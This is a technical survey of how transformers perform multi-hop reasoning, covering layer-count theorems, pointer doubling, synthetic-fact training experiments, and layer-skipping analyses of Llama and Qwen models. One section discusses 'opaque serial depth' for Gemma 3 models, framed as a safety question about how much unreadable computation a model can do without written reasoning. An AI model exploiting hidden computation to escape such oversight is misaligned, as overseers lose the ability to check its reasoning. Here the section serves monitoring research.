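Their task uses a string of letters as its list of facts. To make one hop from a letter, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter and moves to the letter that followed it. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

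A model that followed eight hops one at a time would need at least eight layers. The construction by Sanford and colleagues needs five, with one attention head per layer and vectors whose width does not grow with k. It uses pointer doubling, in which every position in the string works out its own links at the same time:

| Layer | What each position has found after this layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The letter just before it |
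| 2 | The position one hop away |
| 3 | The position two hops away |
| 4 | The position four hops away |
| 5 | The position eight hops away |

Suppose that after layer 2 the vector at the last position contains a one-hop link to position 40. In layer 3 the last position reads the vector at position 40, which by then contains a one-hop link to position 31, so position 31 is two hops from the last position. In layer 4 the last position reads position 31 and gets a two-hop link to position 12, which is four hops away. In layer 5 it reads position 12 and gets a four-hop link, which reaches the position eight hops away.

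Sanford and colleagues give the number of layers for k hops as log₂ k, rounded down, plus 2. This is right when k is a power of two. For other values it seems to be one layer short, because the doubling steps reach at most 2^(L−2) hops after L layers. Three hops would then take four layers, the same as four hops.

They also trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Four-layer models handled up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The models' attention patterns resembled the pointers in the construction. So training can find the parallel method, at least when the prompt contains the facts.

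The matching lower bound is that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. It depends on an unproved conjecture about networks of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that such a network, given the links of a graph, needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to decide whether they form one ring of N nodes or two rings of N/2 nodes.

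Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network can imitate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. They encoded the ring problem as a string of letters, with two hops for each link. After k hops the model has followed k/2 links, which brings it back to the start if there are two rings of k/2 nodes, but only halfway round if there is one ring of k nodes. A transformer that solved the task with far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

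The lower bound applies only when k grows as a power of the prompt length, no faster than its square root, and the vectors are narrow compared with k, so it does not limit a model when k is fixed at a value such as 3.

### When each hop takes a layer of its own

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a task where pointer doubling does not help. Their task is abstract, but a staff rota can illustrate it. The prompt contains a separate rota for each step, listing who replaces whom on each weekday. It then names Ana and ends by asking who replaces her, who replaces that person on Monday, and who replaces the next person on Thursday. Each step after the first depends on the previous answer and on a weekday that appears only at the end.

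Pointer doubling would require the model to link each entry in the Monday rota to the next rota before reading the question, but only the question specifies that the next day is Thursday. With only five weekdays, each entry could store a separate link for every day, so the theorem uses tasks with far more options per step than a vector can hold.

Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot solve every L-step task of this kind if

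Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. With L fixed, the width therefore has to grow as a power of the prompt's length. With L+1 layers, a few heads are enough, and the width only has to grow as a power of log n. The proof needs no unproved conjecture, and theirs was the first result of this kind for transformers with more than one layer.

The two-step case shows why the extra layer is needed. The token that names Ana can look up her replacement in layer 1, because the rotas come earlier in the prompt. The last token can copy that name in layer 2. It then has both the person and the weekday, so it needs layer 3 to find the entry for the final step. A two-layer model has no layer left for this lookup, and earlier tokens can't do it because the weekday comes after them.

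The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the order of the prompt, which in the hard version begins with the rota needed last and ends with the question. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an encoder, a transformer in which every position can also read later tokens. An encoder's first layer can pass the weekdays to every position. Each rota entry then has a definite link to the next, so doubling works again and 2 log₂ L + 1 layers are enough. An ordinary language model could probably use the same method if the question came first. Written reasoning also avoids the bound, since a one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing out L intermediate answers.

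The proof uses a game with L+2 players in a row and one round for each layer. Each player holds one part of the prompt. In every round, each player passes everything they know to all the players earlier in the prompt, who each send back a short reply. The earlier players then forget what they were told, which corresponds to the rule that a vector cannot depend on later tokens. Each reply is at most 2Hdp bits long for every token held by the player who receives it.

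A player with a long part of the prompt can thus receive enough to copy a short part that comes before it. To prevent this, the proof makes each rota much longer than the next one in the prompt. It then goes through the layers one at a time. After each round, it finds a large set of different early rotas that lead to exactly the same messages to later players. Such a set still remains after L rounds. Its rotas differ on at least one answer, but the last player has received the same messages for all of them, so it must be wrong for some.

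Chen and colleagues could prove this only for models that read from left to right. They showed that proving a similar bound for encoders would solve a long-standing open problem about circuits.

### When the facts are in the weights

In the work of Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, the prompt does not contain the facts. A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" names k relations and then an entity. The model knows the facts, so this is the setting of latent recall. Their Theorem 5.1 is that, for some sets of relations, a transformer that answers all k-hop questions correctly must have

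L ≥ k/(8pdH)

layers. It assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the entity, though they may depend on the relations, and that k is at most the number of entities minus two.

The proof counts how many different functions the model can represent:

1. Alice holds the relations and Bob holds the entity. The relations come first in the prompt, so Alice can compute every vector at their positions without knowing the entity.
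2. Bob handles the last four tokens, which are the entity, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon. In every layer, each head brings each of these tokens one weighted sum of Alice's vectors. Alice can compute these sums herself, because the weights do not depend on the entity. There are 4HL sums of pd bits each.
3. Bob can therefore find the answer for any entity from 4LpdH bits. These bits determine the whole function from entities to answers, so the model can distinguish at most 2^(4LpdH) functions of this kind.
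4. Two relations are enough to produce many functions. Put all the entities but one in a ring, and call the remaining one the sink. The relation f moves every entity in the ring one place along. The relation g sends whichever entity is at a marked place to the sink, and leaves the others where they are.
5. Every sequence of k relations without two g's in a row gives a different function, because the entities that end up in the sink show at which points g occurred. There are at least (3/2)^k such sequences.
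6. So 4LpdH must be at least k log₂(3/2), which is more than k/2. Dividing by 4pdH gives the bound.

For k = 3, the sequences are fff, ffg, fgf, gff and gfg. Alice needs only three bits to tell Bob which of these five functions applies, and a single number in one of the model's vectors can hold that. A richer set of relations would not raise the bound much, because Alice can always send the names of the relations. With 1,000 relations, three names would take 30 bits, which fit into two 16-bit numbers. Counting messages in this way will therefore always give a tiny bound for a short chain.

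Once Bob knows the entity and the relations, the proof doesn't count the work of looking up the answer. An MLP with no size limit could also look it up, by storing the answer to every three-hop question in one table. Real models are too small for this. With a million entities and 100 relations, there are up to 100 million single facts but a trillion three-hop questions, and a model such as Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. The theorem does not take into account this size limit, which forces real models to chain facts.

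The assumption that attention does not depend on the entity is plausible for the Imagine question, since the last token can attend to the position of the song title whichever song it is. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way that entity-dependent attention would help, but they could not prove the bound without the assumption. It makes each head deliver the same sum for every entity. If the model could instead fetch different information for each entity, the count in step 3 would no longer hold. The proof also needs the entity to come after the relations, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", because Alice's vectors could otherwise depend on it.

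Another argument drops the assumption about attention but relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Yao and colleagues give an example with only five entities, which each relation rearranges. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length. The argument does not show how fast the number of layers must grow, and growth proportional to log k would be consistent with it.

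### Linear or logarithmic

In the tasks that need only about log k layers, many positions can work on parts of the chain before the starting point is given. Each letter in the letter task's string is one link, and the next link can be computed at that letter's position independently. In the rota task, links depend on weekdays that appear only at the end, so the last position has to follow the chain one lookup at a time.

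Latent recall looks more like the rota task. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", no position holds the fact about Lennon and Ono, so no position can look up that link in advance. The MLPs make the facts available at every position, but a position can use them only once it represents the entity. The bridge entities therefore have to appear one after another.

The model could shorten such a chain by combining the two relations before it knows the entity, treating "the spouse of the performer of" as a single relation. This works well in the example with five entities, because a vector can hold a table of five answers. Neighbouring relations could then merge in pairs, as in pointer doubling, and k hops would take about log k layers. With a million entities, however, the table would need about 20 million bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits.

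A vector could still hold a label for the combined relation, but the label is useful only if the weights store facts under it. They may do so for some relations. For example, "the mother of the mother of" means "the maternal grandmother of", and training texts state facts about maternal grandmothers directly. Few relations combine into one that people write about, so most chains would get no help from this. Those chains most likely use one lookup per step, although no one has proved this without extra assumptions.

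### The bounds at the size of a real model

These theorems give exact formulas, so one can check whether they predict failure at three hops. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and models often run with 16 bits per number. In the formulas, d is the size of one head's output. For LLaMA 2 7B this is 128 numbers, because the heads divide the vector among them, but using the full 4,096 is more favorable to the model. The table shows results for both values.

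| Result | d = 4,096 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the lists before one layer must fail at two lookups (Peng and colleagues) | about 124,000 | about 5,300 |
| Length of the prompt, in tokens, before two layers must fail at two steps (Chen and colleagues) | about 10^1618 | about 10^1233 |
| Layers needed for three hops from the weights (Yao and colleagues) | 0.0000002 | 0.000006 |

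Only the bound by Peng and colleagues has a realistic size. A prompt could hold two lists of 5,300 people each, though it would be long. However, the bound applies only to a single layer, and all the models in question have dozens.

The theorem by Chen and colleagues does not apply to any prompt that a model could read. For two layers, it limits Hdp to n^(1/256), which is about 1.06 for a million tokens. Their definition of a transformer assumes that each number has at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 at that length, so Hdp is at least about 20 even for a model with one head that passes on one number.

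The theorem also pairs L layers with L steps, so for a 32-layer model it would concern chains of 32 steps rather than three. It holds only when L is at most roughly log log n. That limit is about 4 for a million tokens, so the theorem does not cover models with dozens of layers.

With d = 4,096, the bound by Yao and colleagues requires more than one layer only for chains of more than 16 million hops. The small models trained in the same paper needed more layers for longer chains. This is consistent with the direction of the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain how many layers the models needed.

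None of these results therefore predicts that a real model will fail at three hops. The constructions suggest that it could succeed easily, because following three links through facts in the prompt takes four layers with either pointer doubling or one lookup per layer, and current models have 60 or more.

The constructions are efficient because they do each lookup in one layer, while trained models use many. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 spreads a single lookup over most of its 48 layers. If models run out of layers at three hops, it must be because each lookup uses far more layers than necessary, which training could in principle change.

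The theorems also provide little evidence about the storage version of the late-resolution hypothesis, in which the next fact is stored only in layers that the run has already passed. They allow every layer to contain every fact, so they can only show whether there are enough layers.

### Upper limits on the computation in one pass

AI safety researchers want to know how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything down, because people can check written reasoning but can't easily read hidden vectors. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on this computation for Google's Gemma 3 models. For an ordinary transformer, the limit applies to one forward pass.

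They measure depth by the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the model can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps. The depth of a transformer is therefore proportional to its number of layers, and grows only slowly with the width of its vectors and the length of the text.

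| Model | Upper limit on serial steps in one pass, with the longest text it accepts |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, but only 2.6 times the depth. The larger model has 62 layers and the smaller has 26, so each layer accounts for roughly 170 to 190 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, probably have lower depth than models that use a single large MLP in each layer.

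These figures are upper limits, so they can only show that a computation is too deep for the model. Gemma 3 27B could not complete a chain of lookups that needed more than 11,662 serial steps in one pass. Three lookups that used one layer each would take fewer than 600, well within that limit. The real depth may also be lower than the calculated limit, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same result.

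Sheffield, Westover and colleagues proposed a more precise version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Their basic operation is any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a pass may use up to 10^26 of them. They also give stricter rules for which outputs count as readable text and so interrupt the chain.

Sheffield and colleagues report that depth closely follows the number of layers in models with public weights, with some exceptions, and that it has grown slowly in recent years. They expect this to continue as long as developers scale up standard transformers. Designs that pass hidden vectors from one forward pass to the next could increase depth enormously. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

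If the layer-count version of the late-resolution hypothesis fully explained the limit on multi-hop recall, and each hop took as many layers as in GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI's latest models could chain at most about twice as many facts as GPT-4. A larger improvement would have to come from using fewer layers for each hop or learning more combined facts in training.

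## 2024 to 2026: training small transformers on two, three and four hops

The theorems describe transformers with ideal weights and don't show how training spreads facts over the layers. Several groups have studied this by training small transformers on invented facts, such as "entity 412 has relation 7 to entity 1305". No outside text mentions these entities, so the model can't have learned a link between the first and last entity of a chain from an article. The researchers know every fact and chain in the training data, and they can change the number of layers or examples while keeping everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a finished model such as LLaMA 2.

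These models are tiny, and the facts they are trained on are far simpler than natural text. Experiments on them can show what a stack of layers can learn, but large models may fail for other reasons.

### Why the second hop needs its own copy of a fact

The main argument for the storage version comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 individual facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They also chained 95% of the facts into two-hop questions (the chained facts), while the other 5% appeared only on their own (the isolated facts). Each two-hop question consisted of three tokens: an entity and two relations.

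The model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about chained facts. Accuracy on these questions approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps, a delayed jump known as grokking. The delay shrank when training included more two-hop examples per fact. On questions about isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

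Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to trace how the model answers. The first five layers look up the first fact and leave the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The top three layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 but had little effect on the output, so the model was probably relying on memorized answers. During grokking, it learned to do the second lookup in the upper layers.

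Their explanation is that the two-stage method needs less storage. A model that memorizes has to store the answer to every two-hop question, whereas the two-stage method needs at most two copies of each fact. Training penalizes large weights, which favours the method that stores less. No training question uses an isolated fact as its second hop, so training does not produce an upper-layer copy of it.

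A late first hop cannot explain the failures on isolated facts. Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity and the second relation at layer 5 in these questions too. That left three layers for the second hop, which were enough for chained facts. This supports the storage explanation over the layer-count explanation. Larger models learned faster but failed in the same way.

They also trained the model to compare two entities, for example by age. For this task, the model can do both lookups side by side in the lower layers. It handled facts it had seen only on their own as well as chained ones, so it had no general difficulty with isolated facts.

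Finally, they gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so that any fact available in the lower half was also available in the upper half. The model learned to answer questions about isolated facts, though much more slowly than questions about chained facts. Extra depth cannot explain the gain, because the model still had eight layers. The result is consistent with both the storage explanation and a representation mismatch.

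In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), Ye, Yao and colleagues found that the difficulty lies in the second hop. Their 8-layer model eventually learned to start from an isolated fact and continue with a chained one, but it never learned the reverse. When they removed selected facts from the second hop of all training questions but kept them as first hops, the model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts for the second hop.

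In three-hop chains, their model could use an isolated fact only as the first hop. The storage version predicts this, because the second and third lookups both need facts in higher layers. But accuracy alone doesn't show where the model stores those facts.

### Four hops in twelve layers

Yao and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from random weights on chains of two, three and four facts. Their larger data set has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The people form five groups of 100, and every relation leads from a person to someone in the next group. Questions start with a person in the lowest group, so a four-hop question ends in the highest. The model trained on a profile of each person, with all their facts, and a sample of the questions. The test questions were new, and guessing would get about 1% of them right.

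The base budget was 20,000 training questions, half of all possible two-hop questions. The table shows accuracy as the budget grows. A dash means there were not enough different questions for the test.

| Training questions | Multiple of the base budget | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | 2 | – | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 5 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
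| 200,000 | 10 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 20 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | 100 | – | – | 100% |

In this experiment, too little training data caused a fall in accuracy that looked like a limit on depth. With the base amount of training data, accuracy fell from 99.9% at two hops to 2.5% at three. With enough training questions, the same 12-layer architecture reached 100% at both three and four hops.

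The model had enough practice with individual facts. Each hop can use 2,000 different facts (100 people with 20 relations each), so 20,000 questions use each fact about ten times at each hop, whatever the length of the chain. But the number of possible questions grows from 40,000 at two hops to 800,000 at three and 16 million at four. As chains grew longer, the model needed to see a smaller share of these questions (at most a half, a quarter and an eighth), but many more in total.

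Yao and colleagues tested whether the number of relation combinations causes this increase in the budget. They limited the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a few relations each. When each of these hops had only one possible relation, the base budget was enough for 80% accuracy, and the budget needed rose steeply as they allowed more relations. They concluded that the growth in combinations matters more than the number of facts in a chain.

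However, the single-relation case allows a shortcut. If the first two relations never change, the model can memorize one direct link from each of the 100 starting people to the person two hops away. Only two lookups then remain, so the test doesn't show that a chain of four lookups is as easy to learn as a chain of two.

Adding layers did not reduce the data needed. On a smaller data set with 250 people and 10 relations, the 12-layer model needed 5 times the base data budget for three hops and 20 times for four. GPT-2 medium (24 layers) and GPT-2 large (36 layers) needed the same multiples. If long chains were hard to learn because the model had too few layers, tripling the layers should have helped.

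The order of training mattered far more. In curriculum learning, the model trains on two-hop questions first, then on two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally on two-, three- and four-hop questions together. On the larger data set, this cut the budget for four hops from 100 times the base to 5 times. Including the easier questions, the total was about 232,000 questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less, and four hops still needed 100 times the base budget.

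Yao and colleagues found a possible reason by examining the model at different points in training. Without the curriculum, the lookups of the first three bridge entities appeared together around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the model learned the first lookup in the lowest layers and then built the later ones on top. Many pretraining texts state or imply two-hop facts, while longer chains are presumably much rarer, so a large model might get part of such a curriculum without anyone planning it.

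### About one layer for each hop

Yao and colleagues looked for where the model that had learned four hops from 2 million questions computes each entity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an entity from a hidden vector. Only the vector at the last token reliably contained all the entities along the chain, so the model does its lookups there, after it has processed the whole question.

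They then replaced this vector, one layer at a time, with a vector from a question that differed in only one entity of the chain. Changing the first entity affected the answer most at layer 1, changing the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth at higher layers still. The model therefore looks up the entities in order, using roughly one or two layers for each.

In preliminary experiments on how many layers this method needs, they trained models with two to five layers on the smaller data set, using the budgets that were enough for 12 layers.

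| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.4% |

Models needed three layers to pass 90% accuracy on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four hops. Depth therefore limits the length of a chain, consistent with the layer-count version, but each further hop needed only one more layer. At that rate, a 32-layer model could fit far more than three hops. The theorem in the same paper requires only a tiny fraction of a layer here, so the minimum of one layer per hop comes from the training results rather than the theorem. Shallower models might do better with more data, which the experiment did not test.

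A pretrained model may need more layers per hop, since it stores millions of facts and has to recognise names that span several tokens. The smaller data set has only 2,500 facts, and every name in it is a single token.

The design also avoids the problem that the storage version describes. Each person belongs to one group, so a fact about that person always comes at the same hop, and the model needs only one copy of it at the right depth. In ordinary text, John Lennon can be the starting point of one question and the second bridge entity of another. To answer four-hop questions about him in any position, a model without shared weights might need up to four copies of each fact about him. The experiments show that 12 layers are enough when each fact always comes at the same hop, but they don't show whether 12 layers are enough when a fact can come at different hops.

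### Invented facts in large models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned large pretrained models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on 693 chains of two invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with written steps. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

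All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine the facts in the test chains when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city no higher probability than a random city from the test set.

Balesni and colleagues then tested the storage version directly on Llama 3 8B. They taught the model the spouse facts by training only layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts by training only layers 12 to 24, then trained all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice. This should have put the facts in the right order for a two-hop lookup, but accuracy without written steps stayed near chance.

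They give another argument against storage as the only cause. If training put facts into random layers, about half the chains would have the facts in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. This argument is weaker, because the storage explanation does not depend on facts landing in random layers. In Wang and colleagues' account, training puts almost every fact in the lower layers, so accuracy should be near zero.

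The layer experiment is a better test, but it isn't decisive, because fine-tuning included only one two-hop question for every two single facts. Wang and colleagues used ratios of several two-hop questions per fact and found that learning slowed sharply as the ratio fell. Llama may have had too few two-hop examples to learn the two-stage method, whichever layers stored its facts.

Balesni and colleagues also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, and its accuracy did not improve. So the first hop may have failed as well as the second.

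The models did better when one of the facts was real. For example, Llama was trained on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and was then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It recalled the real facts about 65% of the time, so missing knowledge explains only part of the shortfall. Since the person doesn't exist, no training text can have linked her to the answer, so the model must have made both hops to answer correctly.

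Balesni and colleagues did not explain this contrast, but it matches the pattern that Ye and colleagues found. A new fact about an invented person works as a first hop if the model can already use the second fact as a second hop, and pretraining may have taught it to do that with facts about Scala. When both facts are new, the model has not been trained to use the second one that way. Pretraining may have stored facts about Scala in the upper layers, as the storage version requires, or it may have taught the model to represent Scala in a form that works for both hops.

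### The bridge entity as an answer and as a subject

Balesni and colleagues favour a representation mismatch as the cause. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a vector that makes "Hay" the likely next word, but that vector may not work for looking up where Hay was born. They present this as speculation and did not measure the two representations.

Ye and colleagues found that a bridge entity can be decoded from a model's internal vectors before the model can use it to answer the question. At one stage of training, the logit lens could recover the bridge entity in 81% of cases where the first hop was an isolated fact, and a test that ran the vector through the remaining layers recovered it in 99%. The model could not yet answer these questions, and began to succeed only later, as the vectors for the same bridge entity in different questions became more alike.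 This is a reason for caution about studies of pretrained models that treat a decodable bridge entity as a completed first hop.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn from single facts, using nearly the same 8-layer model and data as Wang and colleagues. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the top layer's hidden vector almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. This supports their claim that the upper layers only convert a finished answer into output. For two-hop questions, the formula worked much less well at layer 5, because the second lookup had not happened yet.

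They checked this by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8. In a single fact, the relation's position normally reads the entity's position, and blocking this hardly reduced accuracy. In a two-hop question, the second relation has to read the bridge entity from the position before it, and blocking this cut accuracy almost to zero.

Zhang and colleagues improved second-hop recall by giving layers 6 to 8 of the trained model extra training on isolated facts, with each entity and relation supplied as a hidden vector from layer 5. The extra training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on questions whose second hop was an isolated fact. Three layers are therefore enough for the lookup if they have learned the fact in the form in which they receive it. The result fits the storage and mismatch explanations equally well, because the training puts the facts into the upper layers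 and also teaches those layers to read bridge entities.

Two of their other experiments help separate the explanations. In one, they fed ordinary word vectors for every fact directly into layer 5 during training, so the upper four layers learned all the facts as if they were the bottom layers. In the other, they used the same four layers twice in each pass.

| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary model | Upper layers also trained on every fact | Four layers used twice |
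|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Chained | over 80% | about 6% | 97% |
| Chained | Isolated | almost 0% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | about 4% | 84% |

Storing every fact in the upper layers almost completely fixed the failure on questions with a chained first hop and an isolated second hop, which is strong evidence for the storage version. But accuracy stayed at about 4% when both hops were isolated. The second lookup is the same in both cases, so the remaining problem must be the bridge entity from the first hop. Zhang and colleagues think the extra training stopped the model from representing the same entity the same way in different contexts. This would also explain why accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6% on questions that the ordinary model could answer.

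This may explain why the layer experiment by Balesni and colleagues failed. Both facts in their test chains were isolated, and putting facts in the upper layers helped least for that combination.

Only the model that used its layers twice did well in all three cases. Its vector for a bridge entity at layer 5 was very similar to its vector at layer 1 for the same entity appearing as a word (0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same direction). In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero. On real facts from Wikidata, the looped model was 79% accurate when only the second hop was isolated and 66% when both were. Both explanations fit its success, and they also fit the success of Wang and colleagues' shared weights. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies looped models on chains of any length.

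### Changing the training text instead of the model

Venuto and Venuto found in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) that an ordinary model can learn to compose isolated facts if training presents them differently. In a three-token two-hop question, the bridge entity forms at the second position and the second relation is at the third. In a single fact, the entity is at the first position and the relation is at the second. Venuto and Venuto put a meaningless placeholder in front of each fact to move its entity and relation to the positions they have in the second hop. They trained an 8-layer model on all facts with and without the placeholder, but included two-hop questions only for chained facts.

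The model reached full accuracy on two-hop questions made only of isolated facts, without shared weights or extra layers. It failed on these questions when only the isolated facts appeared in placeholder form. Without two-hop questions in training, it failed even on chained facts. The model seems to need two-hop questions to learn how to combine facts, and chained facts in placeholder form to apply that method to isolated facts.

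These results come from a small set of 200 entities and 20 relations. On a set the size of Wang and colleagues', accuracy on isolated facts improved but did not reach 100% in the same number of training steps. Venuto and Venuto report accuracy but do not trace where the model stores its facts, so their result is consistent with the storage version's claim that training can put facts where the second hop needs them, but does not confirm that training put them in the upper layers.

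Venuto and Venuto also tried the fix that Lin, Chen and Xu proposed for the representation mismatch, which adds training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. When training included these examples but no two-hop questions, accuracy was zero. Lin, Chen and Xu had tested simpler tasks, with up to nine relations in the first hop and only one in the second, while Venuto and Venuto used 20 in both. Aligning the two representations of an entity may be necessary, but in the harder task it was not enough without training on composition.

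Karmim and colleagues found a stricter limit with facts in natural language. They pretrained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday and a university. The models recalled 97% of single facts about people who never appeared in a composed statement, but only about 1% of two-hop facts about them. Accuracy was the same in GPT-2 small, medium and large, which range from 12 to 36 layers.

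Adding composed statements to the pretraining text improved accuracy only on questions about the people they described. The best mixture gave 76% accuracy on new two-hop questions about these people, and still about 1% on questions about everyone else. Statements that named the bridge entity did not help on their own (2% accuracy). Statements that left it out, as a two-hop question does, raised accuracy to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and 71% when written in a structured notation.

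A difference between the two tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of the placeholder method. Venuto and Venuto held back some facts about entities that appeared in other two-hop questions, so the model had practice using those entities in chains. Karmim and colleagues held back whole people, who never appeared as a bridge entity in a composed statement. If the upper layers were never trained on a person as a bridge entity, they may be unable to use that person as one, even if the facts are available.

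Three-hop accuracy was 1–2% in all of these models, including the one that reached 76% at two hops. The added pretraining text contained no three-hop statements, and even the smallest model has 12 layers, as many as the model that learned four hops from Yao and colleagues' questions. The drop at the third hop is therefore what one would expect if each chain length needs its own training, and it cannot be evidence of too few layers.

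## 2025 and 2026: whether pretrained models give each hop its own layers

The 12-layer models that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch looked up the entities of a chain in order, using one or two layers for each. If large pretrained models work the same way, a four-hop question should use more layers than a two-hop question, with the extra lookups in later layers. Of the four groups that have tested this prediction, two found no sign of it, one found some, and one found that the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity did.

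### What the upper half of the stack does

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures how much each layer contributes to a model's computation. Most of its experiments run Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school maths problems from the public GSM8K dataset.

They first measured the ratio of the size of what each layer adds to the size of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio stays roughly level through the lower half of the model and falls sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers.

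A small addition can still matter, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers. They ran a prompt and recorded what every layer added, then ran it again without one layer and compared what all the later layers added. If a later layer builds on the missing one, its addition should change. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed later additions considerably, while skipping one in the upper half changed them much less. Yet upper layers mattered as much as lower ones for predicting the next word. The researchers conclude that upper layers adjust the next word's probabilities largely independently of each other. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since the lens's output starts to converge on the model's final output at about the same depth.

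A second lookup has to build on the first, so if layers above the middle rarely build on each other, a bridge entity resolved above the middle comes too late, even with 40 layers left. Only about half of the layers would then be usable for chained lookups. Biran and colleagues earlier found that in Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, the bridge entity, its transfer and the answer all appeared between layers 27 and 31 on average, in the lower half. The finding that upper layers rarely build on each other also agrees with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that these layers mostly learn to turn a finished answer into output.

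The pattern is weaker in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B departs from it. It uses all its layers, and its lower layers seem to process each token position separately. Positions start to build on what earlier positions have computed only from about layer 40. The layers where a hop can take place may therefore depend on the model family.

### Chain length and the depth score

To test whether longer chains use higher layers, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

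d = Σ ℓ·e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

Here e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. The score rises if a model relies more on its upper layers.

Csordás and colleagues applied the depth score to questions from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), drawing 20 at random for each number of hops. MQuAKE has more than 9,000 questions of two, three or four hops, and was built to test whether editing a fact inside a model also changes the answers that depend on it. The depth score did not rise with the number of hops in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, or in the Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems either.

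A different test on single prompts gave a similar result. The researchers replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the last layer at which the model still used that token. A model that solved a multi-step sum one step at a time would use the later numbers until deeper layers, but Llama 3.1 stopped using all the numbers at about the same layer, near the middle. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but it also showed no sign of useful work on earlier tokens in the upper half of the layers.

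The depth score counts only effects at token positions after the one where a layer was skipped, so it may miss the last lookup in multi-hop recall. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", that lookup may happen at "is", where the model predicts the next token. Skipping the layer responsible would change that prediction, but the score leaves it out. The score could therefore stay the same even if the last lookup moved to later layers as the number of hops grew.

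The choice of questions also weakens the test. With twenty questions per chain length, it can detect only large differences. The questions were random, so they include some that the model gets wrong and some that it can answer through a shortcut, and neither kind necessarily involves a longer computation.

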